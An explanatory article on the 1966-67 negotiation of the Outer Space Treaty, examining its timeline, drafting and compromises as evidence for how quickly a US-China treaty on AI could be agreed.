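# The Outer Space Treaty's quick negotiation as evidence that an AI treaty could be quick

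## The Outer Space Treaty and the argument that an AI treaty could be as quick

The Outer Space Treaty sets the basic rules for what states do in space, including on the Moon and other celestial bodies. The United States and the Soviet Union, rivals in the Cold War and the race to the Moon, agreed on its text through the United Nations in 1966, and it took effect in October 1967. In October 2025 it had 118 parties, including all the major spacefaring states. Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) cite the treaty as evidence that hostile powers can agree on rules for a dangerous new technology. A bolder inference is that, because the drafting took only months, the United States and China could agree on AI just as quickly.

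### What the treaty requires

The treaty has 17 articles and takes up six pages in the United Nations (2002) collection of space law. Article I leaves space free for every state to explore and use. Article II bars states from acquiring the Moon, or any other part of space, by declaring sovereignty over it, by occupying it or by any other means.

The treaty's limits on weapons are in Article IV, and they are stricter on the Moon and other celestial bodies than in orbit. Parties may not put nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction in orbit, install them on celestial bodies or station them anywhere else in space. States may use the Moon and other celestial bodies only for peaceful purposes, and may not set up military bases, test weapons of any type or hold military manoeuvres there, though soldiers may take part in scientific work. These additional restrictions do not apply in orbit,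 so a satellite carrying a conventional weapon does not breach Article IV.

Most of the remaining articles state general duties. Parties must help astronauts in distress, accept liability for damage from their space objects, and consult others before an experiment that might harmfully interfere with other parties' activities. Article VI makes a state responsible for what its companies do in space and requires it to authorise and supervise them. The treaty provides few ways to check compliance and creates no inspection body. Article XII lets parties visit one another's stations on the Moon if they give advance notice and allow visits in return. Article X only requires parties to consider requests to observe launches. A party can leave the treaty on a year's notice.

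The Outer Space Treaty is mostly a principles agreement, which states general duties and leaves detailed rules and most verification for later. A verified-limits agreement caps or bans specific activities and provides a way to check compliance. Article IV contains a specific ban, but the treaty gives the parties almost no way to check compliance with it in orbit.

### Who drafted it, and how a resolution differs from a treaty

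The UN Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space (COPUOS), a committee of the General Assembly, had 28 member states in 1966. Its Legal Subcommittee negotiated most of the treaty at its fifth session that year. The finished text then went to the General Assembly, where every UN member has a vote.

A General Assembly resolution on a subject like this takes effect when the Assembly votes, but it is a recommendation and does not legally bind states. A treaty binds only the states that consent to it, usually by signing and then ratifying it, and only once it enters into force. In 1963 the Assembly adopted Resolution 1884, which called on states to keep weapons of mass destruction out of orbit, and Resolution 1962, the 1963 Declaration, which set out legal principles for space. These resolutions became the basis of the Outer Space Treaty, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Outer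 Space Treaty at a Glance*.

Resolution 2222 of December 1966, which commended the treaty to states, was not binding either. The treaty was open to all states but needed only five ratifications to take effect, and Article XIV required that those five include the United States, the Soviet Union and the United Kingdom.

### The argument in steps

In full, the argument for a quick AI treaty runs as follows.

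1. In the 1960s two hostile powers, the United States and the Soviet Union, faced a new and dangerous technology.
2. They agreed a binding text on it within months.
3. The United States and China are in a similar position over AI today.
4. So the United States and China could agree on AI as fast.

Few people would dispute the claim about the 1960s. The claim about months holds if one counts only the drafting in 1966. The main principles were three years old by then, and the foreword to the United Nations collection describes the extension of international law to space as "gradual and evolutionary". The argument depends most on the comparison with China, which has some support. In *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, Martin and Kelly (2026) argue that mutual restraint on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time, is the rational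 choice for each state. If they are right, both governments have a reason to agree, but they wouldn't necessarily agree quickly, because two parties that want a deal can still spend years negotiating who may inspect what.

The word "could" is also ambiguous. The conclusion may mean only that a quick treaty between rivals is possible, or it may mean that a quick AI treaty is likely or would restrain much. One case is enough to support the weaker claim, and the Outer Space Treaty shows that hostile great powers can settle binding rules for a new technology in under a year.

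Judging whether a quick AI treaty is likely requires knowing how often similar past attempts succeeded and how long the successes took. The Outer Space Treaty is a single success, which is compatible with a success rate of one in two or one in fifty. People also cite it because it worked, so it is not a random sample, and failures are easy to find. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) describes how the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan, an early American proposal to hand dangerous nuclear activities to an international body. Space law has also slowed down. States broadly agree on topics such as removing debris from orbit, but the Belfer Center (2025), a research centre at Harvard, finds no viable pathway today for turning even widely accepted norms into binding law.

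A treaty negotiated quickly may do little to restrain its parties, even if it is binding. The Biological Weapons Convention bans a whole class of weapons but has no formal inspection process, and the Soviet Union ran a secret weapons programme that only defectors revealed. Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024) draw on that case in *Governing dual-use technologies* to argue that an AI agreement will probably need effective verification as its foundation.

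Some advocates of an AI treaty accept this and propose a far-reaching agreement. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, has drafted one to prevent superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses humans. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes restrictions on research and thresholds beyond which the parties would monitor or prohibit training runs. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and Barnett (2026) make verification a key part of the plan because the parties would not trust one another. They also concede that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist. MIRI's proposal is a verified-limits agreement, so the months that states spent on a principles agreement in 1966 are poor evidence of how long it would take.

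### Who uses the treaty in debates about AI

Verity Harding, a former head of policy at the AI company Google DeepMind, is the treaty's best-known advocate in this field. In *Lessons from history* (2020), she responds to doubts in the AI community that global agreement, "even on general principles", is possible. She replies that states concluded the Outer Space Treaty in the middle of the Cold War, at a time "at least as unsafe and complicated as today's world", and that its limited scope was a strength. So she defends the weak conclusion as it applies to principles. She adds that the lessons of the past "cannot be simply superimposed onto the present".

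Harding's only remark on timing is that a global framework existed before anyone landed on the Moon. That is a point about how early the treaty came, not how long the talks lasted. A negotiation that ran from the first satellite in 1957 until 1967 would have met the same deadline. Quartz, in an article on her essay, came a little closer to an argument from speed. It presented keeping the treaty short as a shrewd way of "getting a deal done in time to have a real impact", but added that leaders had to scramble to fill the gaps later. Zia Khan of the Rockefeller Foundation told Quartz that AI would need a rule-making body able to adjust the rules, as well as a first attempt at international law. He also pointed out that algorithms are already everywhere, unlike rockets in the 1960s.

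Article VI of the treaty makes governments responsible for private companies, though it lacks detailed rules for their business. Harding therefore goes too far when she writes that the treaty does not account for companies such as SpaceX. This matters for AI, where companies do most of the development, because the treaty offers at least an outline of how a duty on states can extend to private firms.

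Harding's later book, *AI needs you* (2024), has a chapter on the treaty, alongside cases on in vitro fertilisation and the early internet. *The Most Transformative Tech of Our Time Needs Your Help*, her summary of the book, again draws the lesson that compromise was possible even under the threat of nuclear war. According to a review in the Morning Star, the chapter compares the treaty's subject with the danger from lethal autonomous weapons. That comparison is narrower than one with frontier AI, and probably fairer, since a ban on one class of weapon resembles Article IV.

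The legal scholar Simon Chesterman (2025), in *Silicon Sovereigns*, is less persuaded. Harding calls AI "a new frontier and a blank sheet for global norms", but he replies that neither AI nor space was ever truly blank. He also observes that, in her account, success depended on exceptional leadership by three American presidents. If so, the treaty is a weaker guide to what other leaders would do. Chesterman quotes Harding herself as finding "neither the political will nor capacity" today for leadership that would benefit the whole world.

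PauseAI, a campaign group that wants to halt the training of the most powerful models, discusses the treaty more briefly. *The Feasibility of a Pause* lists it among eight international agreements and institutions, including the Montreal Protocol on ozone and a UN declaration on human cloning, as "empiric evidence of why a treaty like this is possible". The page mentions what the treaty banned and how many states signed it, but makes no claim about speed and acknowledges that regulating AI may take time. Its argument also doesn't depend on the comparison between the two pairs of rivals, because it treats China as far behind and says that China could join somewhat later.

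PauseAI (2024) proposes a treaty much larger in scope than the Outer Space Treaty, to be agreed at a summit and signed by all UN member states. The treaty would create an agency to approve large training runs, and would use data centre inspections and chip tracking to catch violations. The proposal sets no timetable.

EU Cyber Direct's *Could Cyber Diplomacy Learn From Outer Space?*, a 2021 blog article, argues explicitly from the treaty's speed, but about cyberspace rather than AI. It contrasts the "accelerated pace" of the space talks, which took "less than a decade" counted from the first satellite, with the slow progress of UN talks on cyber security, where Russia had first suggested a treaty 23 years earlier. The article also gives four reasons to doubt that the lesson transfers: cyberspace inspires less fear than space did, Washington and Moscow could set the agenda in a way no two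 powers can now, far more states have a stake, and the technology changes too quickly. Much of this would apply to AI too.

Even writers who want fast action on AI tend to argue differently. Koh and Walton (2026), in *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders' Wakeup Call*, call for urgent international legal efforts, which is a claim about how fast states should move, not how fast they can. MIRI takes nuclear non-proliferation as its model. Wasil and colleagues studied five security arrangements for lessons on AI, but the Outer Space Treaty was not one of them. The four-step argument is therefore partly a reconstruction. It adds a claim about speed, which neither Harding nor PauseAI makes, to their claim that rivals can agree.

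### How much weight a precedent can bear

Aaron Scher (2025), who wants a treaty, listed the precedents he finds helpful in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk on MIRI's draft: the nuclear arms control agreements between Washington and Moscow, the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the conventions on biological and chemical weapons, and the Montreal Protocol. The Outer Space Treaty was not on his list. He asked his audience to conclude from these cases only that the things in his draft "have been done before to some extent". The precedents counter the claim that any regulation of AI development is crazy, but he said that they do not show it will be easy and that several of the earlier agreements had flaws.

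Hatz reaches a compatible view in a review of 43 works that compare AI with nuclear technology. Many of the uses she found for the comparison do not require the two technologies to be alike. People can cite a precedent to get an ambitious proposal a hearing, or to warn of what will fail, even when nobody could copy the policy itself. But a forecast of how long a negotiation will take depends on the cases being alike in whatever made the first one fast.

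Scher listed several ways in which AI differs from his precedents. Governments own nuclear weapons, while private companies build AI. The same gains in capability that make AI useful also make it dangerous. The money at stake is also far greater. Scher put the market for the chemicals banned by the Montreal Protocol at about $10 billion, and the stock-market value of the chipmaker Nvidia alone at $4 trillion. The comparison is rough because the size of a market and the value of a company are different measures. One difference favors a quick treaty. A nuclear arsenal gives its owner an advantage, whereas a misaligned superintelligence would destroy the country that built it along with everyone else. Two governments that believed this would have a strong reason to settle quickly, but Scher also noted that AI is not yet universally seen as dangerous.

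## How long the negotiation took, and how that compares with other treaties

The Outer Space Treaty has a reputation for speed because countries agreed on its text in seven months. President Lyndon B. Johnson called for a treaty on 7 May 1966 and announced an agreed text on 8 December. But the UN had been working on the same principles for years, and the treaty did not take effect until October 1967, so the length of the negotiation depends on what one counts as part of it.

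### The chronology of 1966 and 1967

In his *Statement by the President on the Need for a Treaty* (1966), Johnson proposed a treaty on the Moon and other celestial bodies. "We should not lose time," he urged, and he asked Arthur Goldberg, the American ambassador to the United Nations, to seek early talks. On 9 May Goldberg wrote to the chairman of COPUOS to request an early meeting of the Legal Subcommittee. On 30 May the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, asked the General Assembly to take up the subject at its autumn session and proposed four principles. These looked quite similar to Johnson's, according to *The Evolution of the Outer Space Treaty* by the NASA lawyers Dembling and Arons (1967).

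The United States and the Soviet Union both submitted full drafts on 16 June. The Soviets still wanted to wait for the Assembly's session, which opened in September, but on 17 June they changed their minds and even suggested starting before 12 July, the date the Americans had proposed. Within about a week the two sides had agreed to start on 12 July in Geneva, the Soviets' preferred location. The Soviet change of mind brought the talks forward by about two months.

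The Legal Subcommittee met in Geneva from 12 July to 4 August. Its *Interim Report by the Chairman* (1966) records fifteen meetings, plus a working group that produced nine texts in about a week, one with a few words still in dispute. Delegates reconvened in New York from 12 to 16 September and adjourned without a deal, mainly because they could not agree on access to satellite tracking stations. Dembling and Arons write that for a time it appeared agreement "would be postponed indefinitely".

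American and Soviet diplomats kept talking through the autumn, both to each other and to states that already hosted American tracking stations. On 30 November, Goldberg reported that four legal problems were still unresolved, according to the U.S. Department of State's *Editorial Note*. Eight days later, Johnson announced that COPUOS had agreed on a text. The General Assembly endorsed it unanimously in Resolution 2222 on 19 December.

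The treaty opened for signature in Washington, London and Moscow on 27 January 1967, and sixty states signed in Washington that day. Johnson sent it to the Senate on 7 February, and the Senate approved it on 25 April. Time reported the vote as 88 to 0 in *Foreign Relations*, but the roll-call database Voteview lists one vote against in *90th Congress > Senate > Vote 72* (1967). Johnson ratified the treaty on 24 May. The United States deposited its ratification on 10 October, and the treaty entered into force the same day.

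### Where the count starts and stops

The treaty took between four weeks and ten years, depending on the start and end dates chosen. Each interval is relevant to a different question about AI.

| Counted from | Counted to | Length | Question about an AI treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal Subcommittee sessions only | – | 29 calendar days | How long must delegates meet once both sides have similar drafts? |
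| Both drafts, 16 June 1966 | Agreed text, 8 December 1966 | 175 days | How long does it take to merge two drafts? |
| Johnson's statement, 7 May 1966 | Agreed text, 8 December 1966 | 215 days | How soon after a leader's proposal could there be a text? |
| Johnson's statement, 7 May 1966 | Opening for signature, 27 January 1967 | 265 days | How soon could governments sign? |
| Johnson's statement, 7 May 1966 | Entry into force, 10 October 1967 | 521 days | How soon could the rules bind anyone? |
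| 1963 Declaration, December 1963 | Resolution 2222, December 1966 | 3 years | How long does it take to turn agreed principles into a treaty text? |
| First UN principles for space, December 1961 | Resolution 2222, December 1966 | 5 years | How long does it take if the starting point is only a few basic principles? |
| Sputnik, the first satellite, October 1957 | Entry into force, October 1967 | 10 years | How long after a technology arrives do binding rules follow? |

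The most striking figure, 29 days, is also the least useful, because it leaves out the 83 days of bargaining between the New York session and the announcement. Those 83 days make up nearly half of the time between the drafts and the agreed text, and the treaty came closest to failing during them.

Even within Johnson's administration, people counted from different dates. Johnson (1966), in *Statement by the President Announcing the Reaching of an Agreement*, dated progress from 7 May, the day of his own proposal. His secretary of state, Dean Rusk, counted from the launch of Sputnik in 1957. According to the published text of Johnson's *Remarks at the Signing of the Treaty on Outer Space* (1967), Rusk took satisfaction in presenting a treaty "within 10 years" of the launch. The space-law scholar Eilene Galloway (1997), in *The United States and the 1967 Treaty on Outer Space*, also counts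 from 1957, writing that the treaty was "actually 10 years in the making" and that states were already complying with its guiding principles during that decade.

The Outer Space Treaty has also been used as an example of how slow space law is. *SPS International Agreements*, a 1978 Space Studies Institute study of solar power satellites, traces the treaty back slightly further, to a British proposal of 29 August 1957 on controlling weapons in space. The study was written to warn planners against "false hopes" of a quick agreement on their own project.

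The figures of 215 and 265 days are the relevant ones for the claim that the United States and China could agree on AI within months. They show how quickly two rivals can agree once their leaders want a treaty and the main principles are no longer in dispute. If the principles are still disputed, the intervals of three and five years are a better guide. The ten-year interval matters most to anyone who worries that the technology will develop faster than the rules. If the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 is AI's equivalent of Sputnik, which is debatable, the same schedule would produce binding rules in late 2032.

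### A forecast from five groups of treaties

One treaty can't show how long negotiations normally take. In 2023 Oliver Guest, of the research organisation Rethink Priorities, used five reference classes, or sets of similar past cases, to estimate how long the United States and China would need to reach an agreement on AI. He had in mind a demanding agreement that would prohibit training runs likely to produce powerful AI systems with aims their developers did not intend, and would check compliance through on-chip mechanisms and on-site inspections. That makes it a verified-limits agreement, unlike the Outer Space Treaty.

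| Guest's reference class | Weight | Mean duration |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic nuclear arms control between Washington and Moscow | 10% | 3.4 years |
| First agreements on key categories of nuclear weapons | 20% | 3.9 years |
| Nuclear safeguards agreements with richer countries | 20% | 9.4 years |
| Multilateral agreements since 1945 | 20% | 2.9 years |
| Multilateral security agreements since 1945 that a great power proposed | 30% | 3.2 years |

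Multiplying each mean by its weight and adding the results (0.34 + 0.78 + 1.88 + 0.58 + 0.96) gives an average of about 4.5 years, which Guest describes as the time from the start of formal negotiations to signature. By that measure, the Outer Space Treaty took 199 days, from 12 July 1966 to 27 January 1967. That is about 0.55 years, or roughly an eighth of his average.

The comparison is not quite like for like, because the classes in the average are not all measured the same way. Both multilateral classes start from the first written proposal. If Johnson's statement counts as that proposal, the space treaty took 0.73 years, against a mean of 3.2 for security agreements that a great power proposed. For the safeguards class, which covers agreements between individual countries and the International Atomic Energy Agency, Guest counts from the date a country joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty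 to the date its safeguards agreement took effect. Some of those years may have passed without any negotiation. This class has a fifth of the weight but supplies about two-fifths of the average. Without it, and with the other weights scaled up, the mean falls to 2.66 ÷ 0.8, or about 3.3 years, and the space treaty was still about six times as fast.

Guest forecasts that the AI agreement would take four years, with a 90% interval of two to eight. He counts from what he calls a risk awareness moment, after which concern about extreme risks from AI is high enough to make extreme measures possible. He assumes that this moment has come for both policymakers and the public, and that the two governments respond by seriously seeking an agreement. Even with that much concern and strong advocacy, he put the chance of serious negotiations at only about 40%. The four-year forecast therefore applies only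 if the effort succeeds, and most of the uncertainty is about whether the talks would start.

He shortened his estimate mainly because frightened leaders would want to move quickly. He also thought that preparatory work could help, and that negotiators might use language models to find compromises. On the other hand, he expected AI to be somewhat harder to verify than many of the capabilities in his reference classes, and international agreements seem to have become rarer since the Cold War. Leaders might also stall deliberately to learn which safety measures work before committing to any.

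The Bristol AI Safety Centre's initial guess for the same agreement was shorter, at one to two years after a risk awareness moment. It suggests that governments might agree in principle first and settle the details later, roughly as they did with the Outer Space Treaty. The centre's own forecast uses Guest's four years instead, because he had researched the question more thoroughly. Even one to two years is longer than the 265 days between Johnson's statement and the treaty's opening for signature.

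### Picking a treaty because it was fast

People who want to show that a treaty can be negotiated quickly are drawn to the Outer Space Treaty because it was quick, so they can't treat its speed as typical. Choosing a different treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union from the same period could lead to almost any conclusion about how long negotiations take.

The final talks on the 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water were even shorter. They took less than two weeks in Moscow that July, but negotiations on a test ban had begun in 1958 and had repeatedly failed, largely over inspections. In April 1963 the United States and Britain were asking for seven inspections a year on Soviet soil, while the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had offered two or three. According to an official history of the American arms control agency, which the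 LBJ Library (2025) has put online, the treaty excluded underground tests because there was no further progress on them. The final talks could be quick because the negotiators had dropped the part of the ban that needed inspections.

START, the 1991 treaty on strategic nuclear weapons, suggests that an AI treaty could be slow to negotiate. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a proposal on the website If Anyone Builds It for a ban on superintelligence, says that START followed "nine years of intermittent negotiation". START limited each side to deploying 6,000 warheads on 1,600 missiles and bombers. Like the agreement that Guest studied, it set numerical limits and needed ways to check them, so it is a closer match for his proposal than the Outer Space Treaty.

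The Legal Subcommittee's work on another agreement is a better test of whether the rivals or the forum explain the speed. From 1962 it discussed the narrow humanitarian subject of rescuing astronauts and returning them home. Dembling and Arons report that the delegates had nearly finished by October 1965, but the General Assembly did not endorse the text until December 1967, when Johnson issued his *Statement by the President on the United Nations Agreement*. The same committee thus took more than five years to complete a smaller treaty. The Outer Space Treaty was finished first because its negotiators settled for a short article on the subject and left the details for later.

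Negotiations can take longer when states want institutions as well as principles, as they did for the seabed. The Space Studies Institute points out that delegates to the UN conference on the law of the sea had accepted basic principles very similar to the first three articles of the Outer Space Treaty, but they also wanted a body to manage the seabed's resources. The issue reached the UN in 1967, and in July 1977 they still had no final agreement on how that body would work.

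In *Evolution of Treaties*, a Secure World Foundation study based on 21 interviews and case studies of ten treaties, Bennett (2025) concludes that most arms control treaties are "decades in the making". States typically work out definitions and methods of verification long in advance, then wait for a political opening. Bennett also finds that negotiators are far more likely to conclude a text if it has no specific verification regime. The test ban and the Outer Space Treaty fit that finding, but he chose his ten cases partly because they were widely ratified and well complied with, so they are also a sample of successes.

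Guest's averages have the same weakness. A mean of three or four years covers only negotiations that produced a treaty, because those that never did have no duration to include. Guest looked hard for data on the share of proposed agreements that states conclude and found none he considered good. Without that share, nobody can turn an average duration into the expected wait for a treaty that governments have not begun to negotiate.

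### From signature to binding rules

Some states sign a treaty but never ratify it. *Signed but Not Sealed* (Andersson Sundén, Sánchez García and colleagues, 2026) studies this gap using a database of 128 arms control agreements at Uppsala University. It puts the gap at 27% for the Outer Space Treaty, among the larger ones it reports. The Arms Control Association counted 115 parties and 23 signatories that had not ratified in June 2024, which would be only 17% of the total. The 27% figure probably leaves out states that joined later without signing first.

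These percentages measure how many states failed to finish ratifying, not how long the others took. Those failures did not delay the Outer Space Treaty, because it needed only five ratifications to take effect. A treaty between the United States and China alone would need both to ratify, so either country could stop it.

Andersson Sundén and colleagues found no statistically significant relationship between the gap and the number of verification mechanisms, the presence of dispute procedures, or whether an agreement was bilateral. If anything, agreements with more verification had slightly smaller gaps. This is mildly encouraging for a strict AI treaty, since tough inspections might be expected to make ratification less likely, but the data cover only agreements that states had already negotiated.

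The researchers suspect, from earlier literature and individual cases rather than their statistics, that domestic politics matters more. An American treaty needs a two-thirds vote in the Senate, which rejected the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1999. In China, they see the main obstacles as strategic calculation and bargaining between the foreign ministry, the military and other agencies. In 1967 the Senate approved the Outer Space Treaty in just 77 days, without serious opposition.

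Governments can avoid this step by making a political agreement instead of a treaty, as the negotiators of the Iran nuclear deal did. Guest gave at least a 40% chance that an AI agreement would be less formal than a treaty, at least initially. A less formal agreement would save time, but a later government could abandon it more easily, as the United States did with the Iran deal.

Guest also thought it about 70% likely that an AI agreement would be in force, or that states would mostly be following it, within six months of signature. The Outer Space Treaty took more than eight months to enter into force, even though the General Assembly had endorsed it unanimously and there was almost nothing to inspect. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which has an inspection body, took more than four years, from January 1993 to April 1997.

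## Why Washington and Moscow could agree quickly, and what they left unsettled

Five conditions probably explain why Washington and Moscow agreed so quickly in 1966. The negotiators had most of the text before they met, and they expected people to land on the Moon within a few years. Both governments seem to have wanted to show that they could cooperate during the Vietnam War. Neither had to cancel many of its plans, and both were willing to leave difficult subjects for later. The evidence is stronger for some of these than for others.

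### Most of the text already existed

In *The Province of All Mankind*, the historian Stephen Buono (2025) reports that Goldberg later recalled that the American and Soviet delegations were in 80 percent agreement when the talks opened. Both drafts borrowed from earlier agreements, sometimes word for word. On 4 August 1966 the Indian delegate, Krishna Rao, said that eight of the nine articles agreed in Geneva came from the 1963 Declaration and that the ninth, on nuclear weapons in space, came from Resolution 1884 (United Nations, *Summary Record of the Seventy-First Meeting*, 1966).

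Some of this text was even older. A 1961 General Assembly resolution had applied international law to space and ruled out national claims there. Much of what the Outer Space Treaty requires on the Moon is modelled on the Antarctic Treaty of 1959, which bars military bases, manoeuvres and weapons tests in Antarctica and lets the parties inspect one another's stations. The 1963 test ban had outlawed nuclear explosions in space.

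The two drafts had so much in common that some articles needed almost no negotiation. Article II, the ban on national claims, "provoked only a few minutes of debate", according to Dembling and Arons, because both drafts worded it nearly identically. The Americans also accepted the Soviet articles on rescue, liability and responsibility for private companies with only small changes, because those articles restated the 1963 Declaration.

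This is the best-documented of the five conditions, because anyone can compare the texts. But it can't explain why the treaty came in 1966, when the 1963 Declaration had been available for more than two years. According to the United Nations' *Summary Record of the Seventy-Third Meeting* (1966), Platon Morozov, who led the Soviet delegation, told the Legal Subcommittee that drafting could have begun in 1963 if the United States had not opposed it. He was trying to win an argument, but some American officials had indeed been wary of writing space law too early. Buono quotes State Department and NASA lawyers who argued in the late 1950s for letting events shape the law first.

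An advanced draft wasn't enough for quick agreement either, since the separate treaty on rescuing astronauts had one and was still long delayed. *Outer Space*, a telegram apparently sent in September 1965 by the American mission to the United Nations (USUN), reported that Moscow was unwilling to conclude it. The diplomats couldn't tell whether the reason was Vietnam, Soviet rivalry with China or worries about military secrets.

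### The Moon landings as a deadline

In December 1965 Goldberg told the General Assembly that the world would need a treaty on the Moon within a few years. Less than two months later the Soviet probe Luna 9 made the first soft landing there and sent back photographs. The American probe Surveyor 1 landed in early June, after Johnson proposed a treaty on 7 May but two weeks before the two governments submitted their drafts. State Department lawyers worried that astronauts might reach the Moon before any treaty ruled out territorial claims.

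Delegates in Geneva shared this concern. Dembling (1997), a member of the American delegation, recalls in *Negotiating Issues in Forming the 1967 Treaty on Outer Space* that they thought regulation had to come before either country made a crewed landing. The Belgian delegate said that the Legal Subcommittee wanted "maximum results in a minimum time" and should confine itself to essential and urgent issues. The deadline therefore affected the treaty's content as well as its timing, because it gave delegates a reason to settle for principles.

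Statements by Washington and Moscow are evidence that they saw the coming Moon landings as a deadline, but the deadline did not force anyone to compromise. The landings were just as close in September, when the New York session ended in deadlock.

### What each government wanted from a deal

Buono reports that after the Geneva session, Secretary of State Rusk told Goldberg to settle the remaining issues as soon as possible. Rusk thought early success would prove that Washington and Moscow could work together despite the war in Vietnam, and he hoped to finish before other subjects, such as communications satellites, complicated the talks.

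The State Department's *Memorandum for President Johnson* gave him three objectives for his planned meeting with Gromyko on 10 October. He was to persuade the Soviets and the rest of the world that the United States was seeking peace in Vietnam, to worsen the quarrel between Moscow and Beijing, and to show that Washington wanted to ease tensions despite the war. The space treaty was one of several agenda items that could serve the third objective.

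Soviet motives are much less clear. On 4 October, six days before the meeting, the Soviets accepted two American compromises and softened their position on tracking stations. In *Memorandum From the President's Special Assistant (Rostow) to President Johnson*, Walt Rostow passed on Goldberg's opinion that they were trying to create a good atmosphere for Gromyko. Goldberg had feared that Moscow would instead make progress on the treaty depend on other matters. The timing fits his explanation, but that explanation is still an American interpretation of Soviet behaviour.

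Politics had helped space law advance once before. In the summer of 1963, *Memorandum From the Assistant Secretary of State for International Organization Affairs (Cleveland)*, by the State Department officials Cleveland and Meeker, recommended a new approach to Moscow because the test-ban talks and the Soviet split with China had improved the prospects. Parts of the paper they wanted to give Moscow appeared in the 1963 Declaration that December. The Vietnam War gave Washington a reason to want a treaty in 1966, but American diplomats suspected that it had also made Moscow reluctant to finish the rescue agreement.

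### Neither side gave up much

The United States had renounced orbital nuclear weapons before the treaty talks began. A paper released by the NRO, the American spy-satellite agency, quotes the deputy defence secretary Roswell Gilpatric as saying the country had "no program to place any weapons of mass destruction into orbit". President Kennedy repeated the policy in September 1963. Missiles on land or in submarines were cheaper and more accurate than bombs in orbit, so the United States gave up little by agreeing to the ban.

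The treaty also left alone the military uses of space that both governments valued, and both already had military satellites. India and several other states wanted to reserve all of space for peaceful purposes, as the treaty does for the Moon, and Rao said it would be "meaningless" otherwise. The Soviet delegate replied that the question would have to wait. Dembling and Arons explain that a ban on military satellites would have brought in controversies that belonged to the separate disarmament talks.

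General Earle Wheeler, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told senators in 1967 that the treaty would not stop American military work in space. He expected that work to increase, with more reconnaissance to check Soviet compliance and more research on anti-satellite weapons. Cyrus Vance, then deputy defence secretary, admitted that the Soviets could put a few nuclear weapons in orbit without detection, but thought that so few would not be a serious threat. The low military value of a few orbiting weapons helps explain why the Senate could accept a ban that nobody could fully verify.

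It is well established that the United States gave up little, at least in the short term. The claim that it agreed quickly for this reason is an inference, though a strong one. It is less certain that the Soviet Union gave up little, because it was testing a weapon that came close to what the treaty prohibited.

### Merging the two drafts

The American draft, in the United Nations' *Draft Treaty Governing the Exploration of the Moon and Other Celestial Bodies* (1966), was narrower in scope than the Soviet draft but required more openness.

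| Subject | American draft | Soviet position | Final treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area covered | Celestial bodies only | All of space | All of space |
| Reports on activities | Compulsory, to the UN Secretary-General | Voluntary | To the greatest extent "feasible and practicable" |
| Visits to stations on the Moon | "At all times" | By agreement on timing, with reciprocity | Reciprocity and reasonable advance notice |
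| Military equipment on the Moon | Allowed for peaceful purposes | Banned | Allowed for peaceful purposes |
| Tracking stations abroad | No provision | Equal access for all parties | A duty to consider requests equally |

The Americans quickly accepted the Soviet proposal that the treaty cover a wider area. India, Austria, Japan, France and Mexico all preferred it, and it did not interfere with any American plans. In return, Morozov agreed to consider American proposals on reporting and access. The Soviets also wanted to add the vague word "installations" to the ban on military bases and to prohibit military equipment altogether. The Americans accepted the added word, and the Soviets agreed to allow military equipment.

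Washington and Moscow took longer to agree on reporting. The Soviets objected to any general duty to inform the Secretary-General, though they accepted a specific duty to report dangers to astronauts. The two sides settled on a phrase from the Antarctic Treaty that requires reporting only so far as it is "feasible and practicable". A state with something to hide can easily claim that reporting it is impracticable.

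The American draft also let any party take a dispute to the International Court of Justice. The final treaty has no such clause, so there is no court to settle what its vaguer phrases mean.

### Inspection and tracking stations

The United States wanted access to stations on the Moon at all times, without the owner's consent. The Soviets argued that an unexpected visit could endanger astronauts, a concern that Japan and Italy shared. The word "reciprocity" was a harder problem, because several delegates feared that a state could close its own stations by never asking to visit anyone else's. Goldberg accepted the word on the understanding that a state could be refused a visit only if it had refused one itself.

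In New York on 12 September, the Americans dropped the words "at all times" and proposed reasonable advance notice of inspections instead. Goldberg later assured the Senate that the notice requirement did not give the host a veto. He also argued that for the foreseeable future it would be extremely hard to do anything forbidden on the Moon undetected. Inspection was therefore easier to compromise on than in the test-ban talks, where inspectors would have gone to Soviet territory.

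The dispute over tracking stations began with a sentence in the Soviet draft that required parties to give "equal conditions" to states exploring space. On 29 July, near the end of the Geneva session, the Soviets made clear that this meant ground stations. If Brazil let the United States track satellites from its territory, for example, it would have to offer the Soviet Union the same opportunity. Goldberg objected that the proposal would reward states that refused to cooperate, since a country that hosted no foreign stations would owe nothing. Morozov answered that Washington had tracking agreements with 23 countries and wanted to keep the Soviet Union from using the same facilities.

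Many of the objections came from countries that would have had to provide land for the stations. Australia, Brazil, Japan and Mexico, which already had agreements with Washington, insisted on negotiating their own arrangements. Rusk warned Gromyko on 22 September that the two powers might be "the only two countries signing the outer space agreement". Goldberg offered a duty to consider requests, and Gromyko told the Americans to "show more imagination". The final Article X is nevertheless close to Goldberg's offer. A party must consider requests on an equal basis, but the host and requesting governments still have to agree on any station.

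Buono describes the outcome as an exchange in which the Soviets dropped their demand for equal access to tracking stations and the Americans accepted reciprocity and advance notice for visits to the Moon. The exchange looks less direct given that Goldberg had already offered both terms in mid-September and the Soviets still held out for weeks. Opposition from the host countries probably did more to change their minds. Buono adds that Moscow disliked the idea that equal access might entitle the Americans to build stations on Soviet soil.

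### What developing countries won

Poorer countries had little hope of reaching space soon, but they did not want the space powers to keep the benefits for themselves. The Soviet draft mentioned benefiting all peoples, whatever their level of development, only in its preamble. Brazil asked to move the phrase into the binding text, and it became part of Article I. The United Arab Republic, as Egypt was then called, proposed that space powers also commit to providing facilities to other states, but this proposal failed.

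The change to Article I may have had little practical effect. When senators asked whether the United States would have to share its communications satellites, Goldberg answered that the article stated general goals and that any sharing would require separate agreements. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee put on record that the United States would still decide how to share the results of its space programme.

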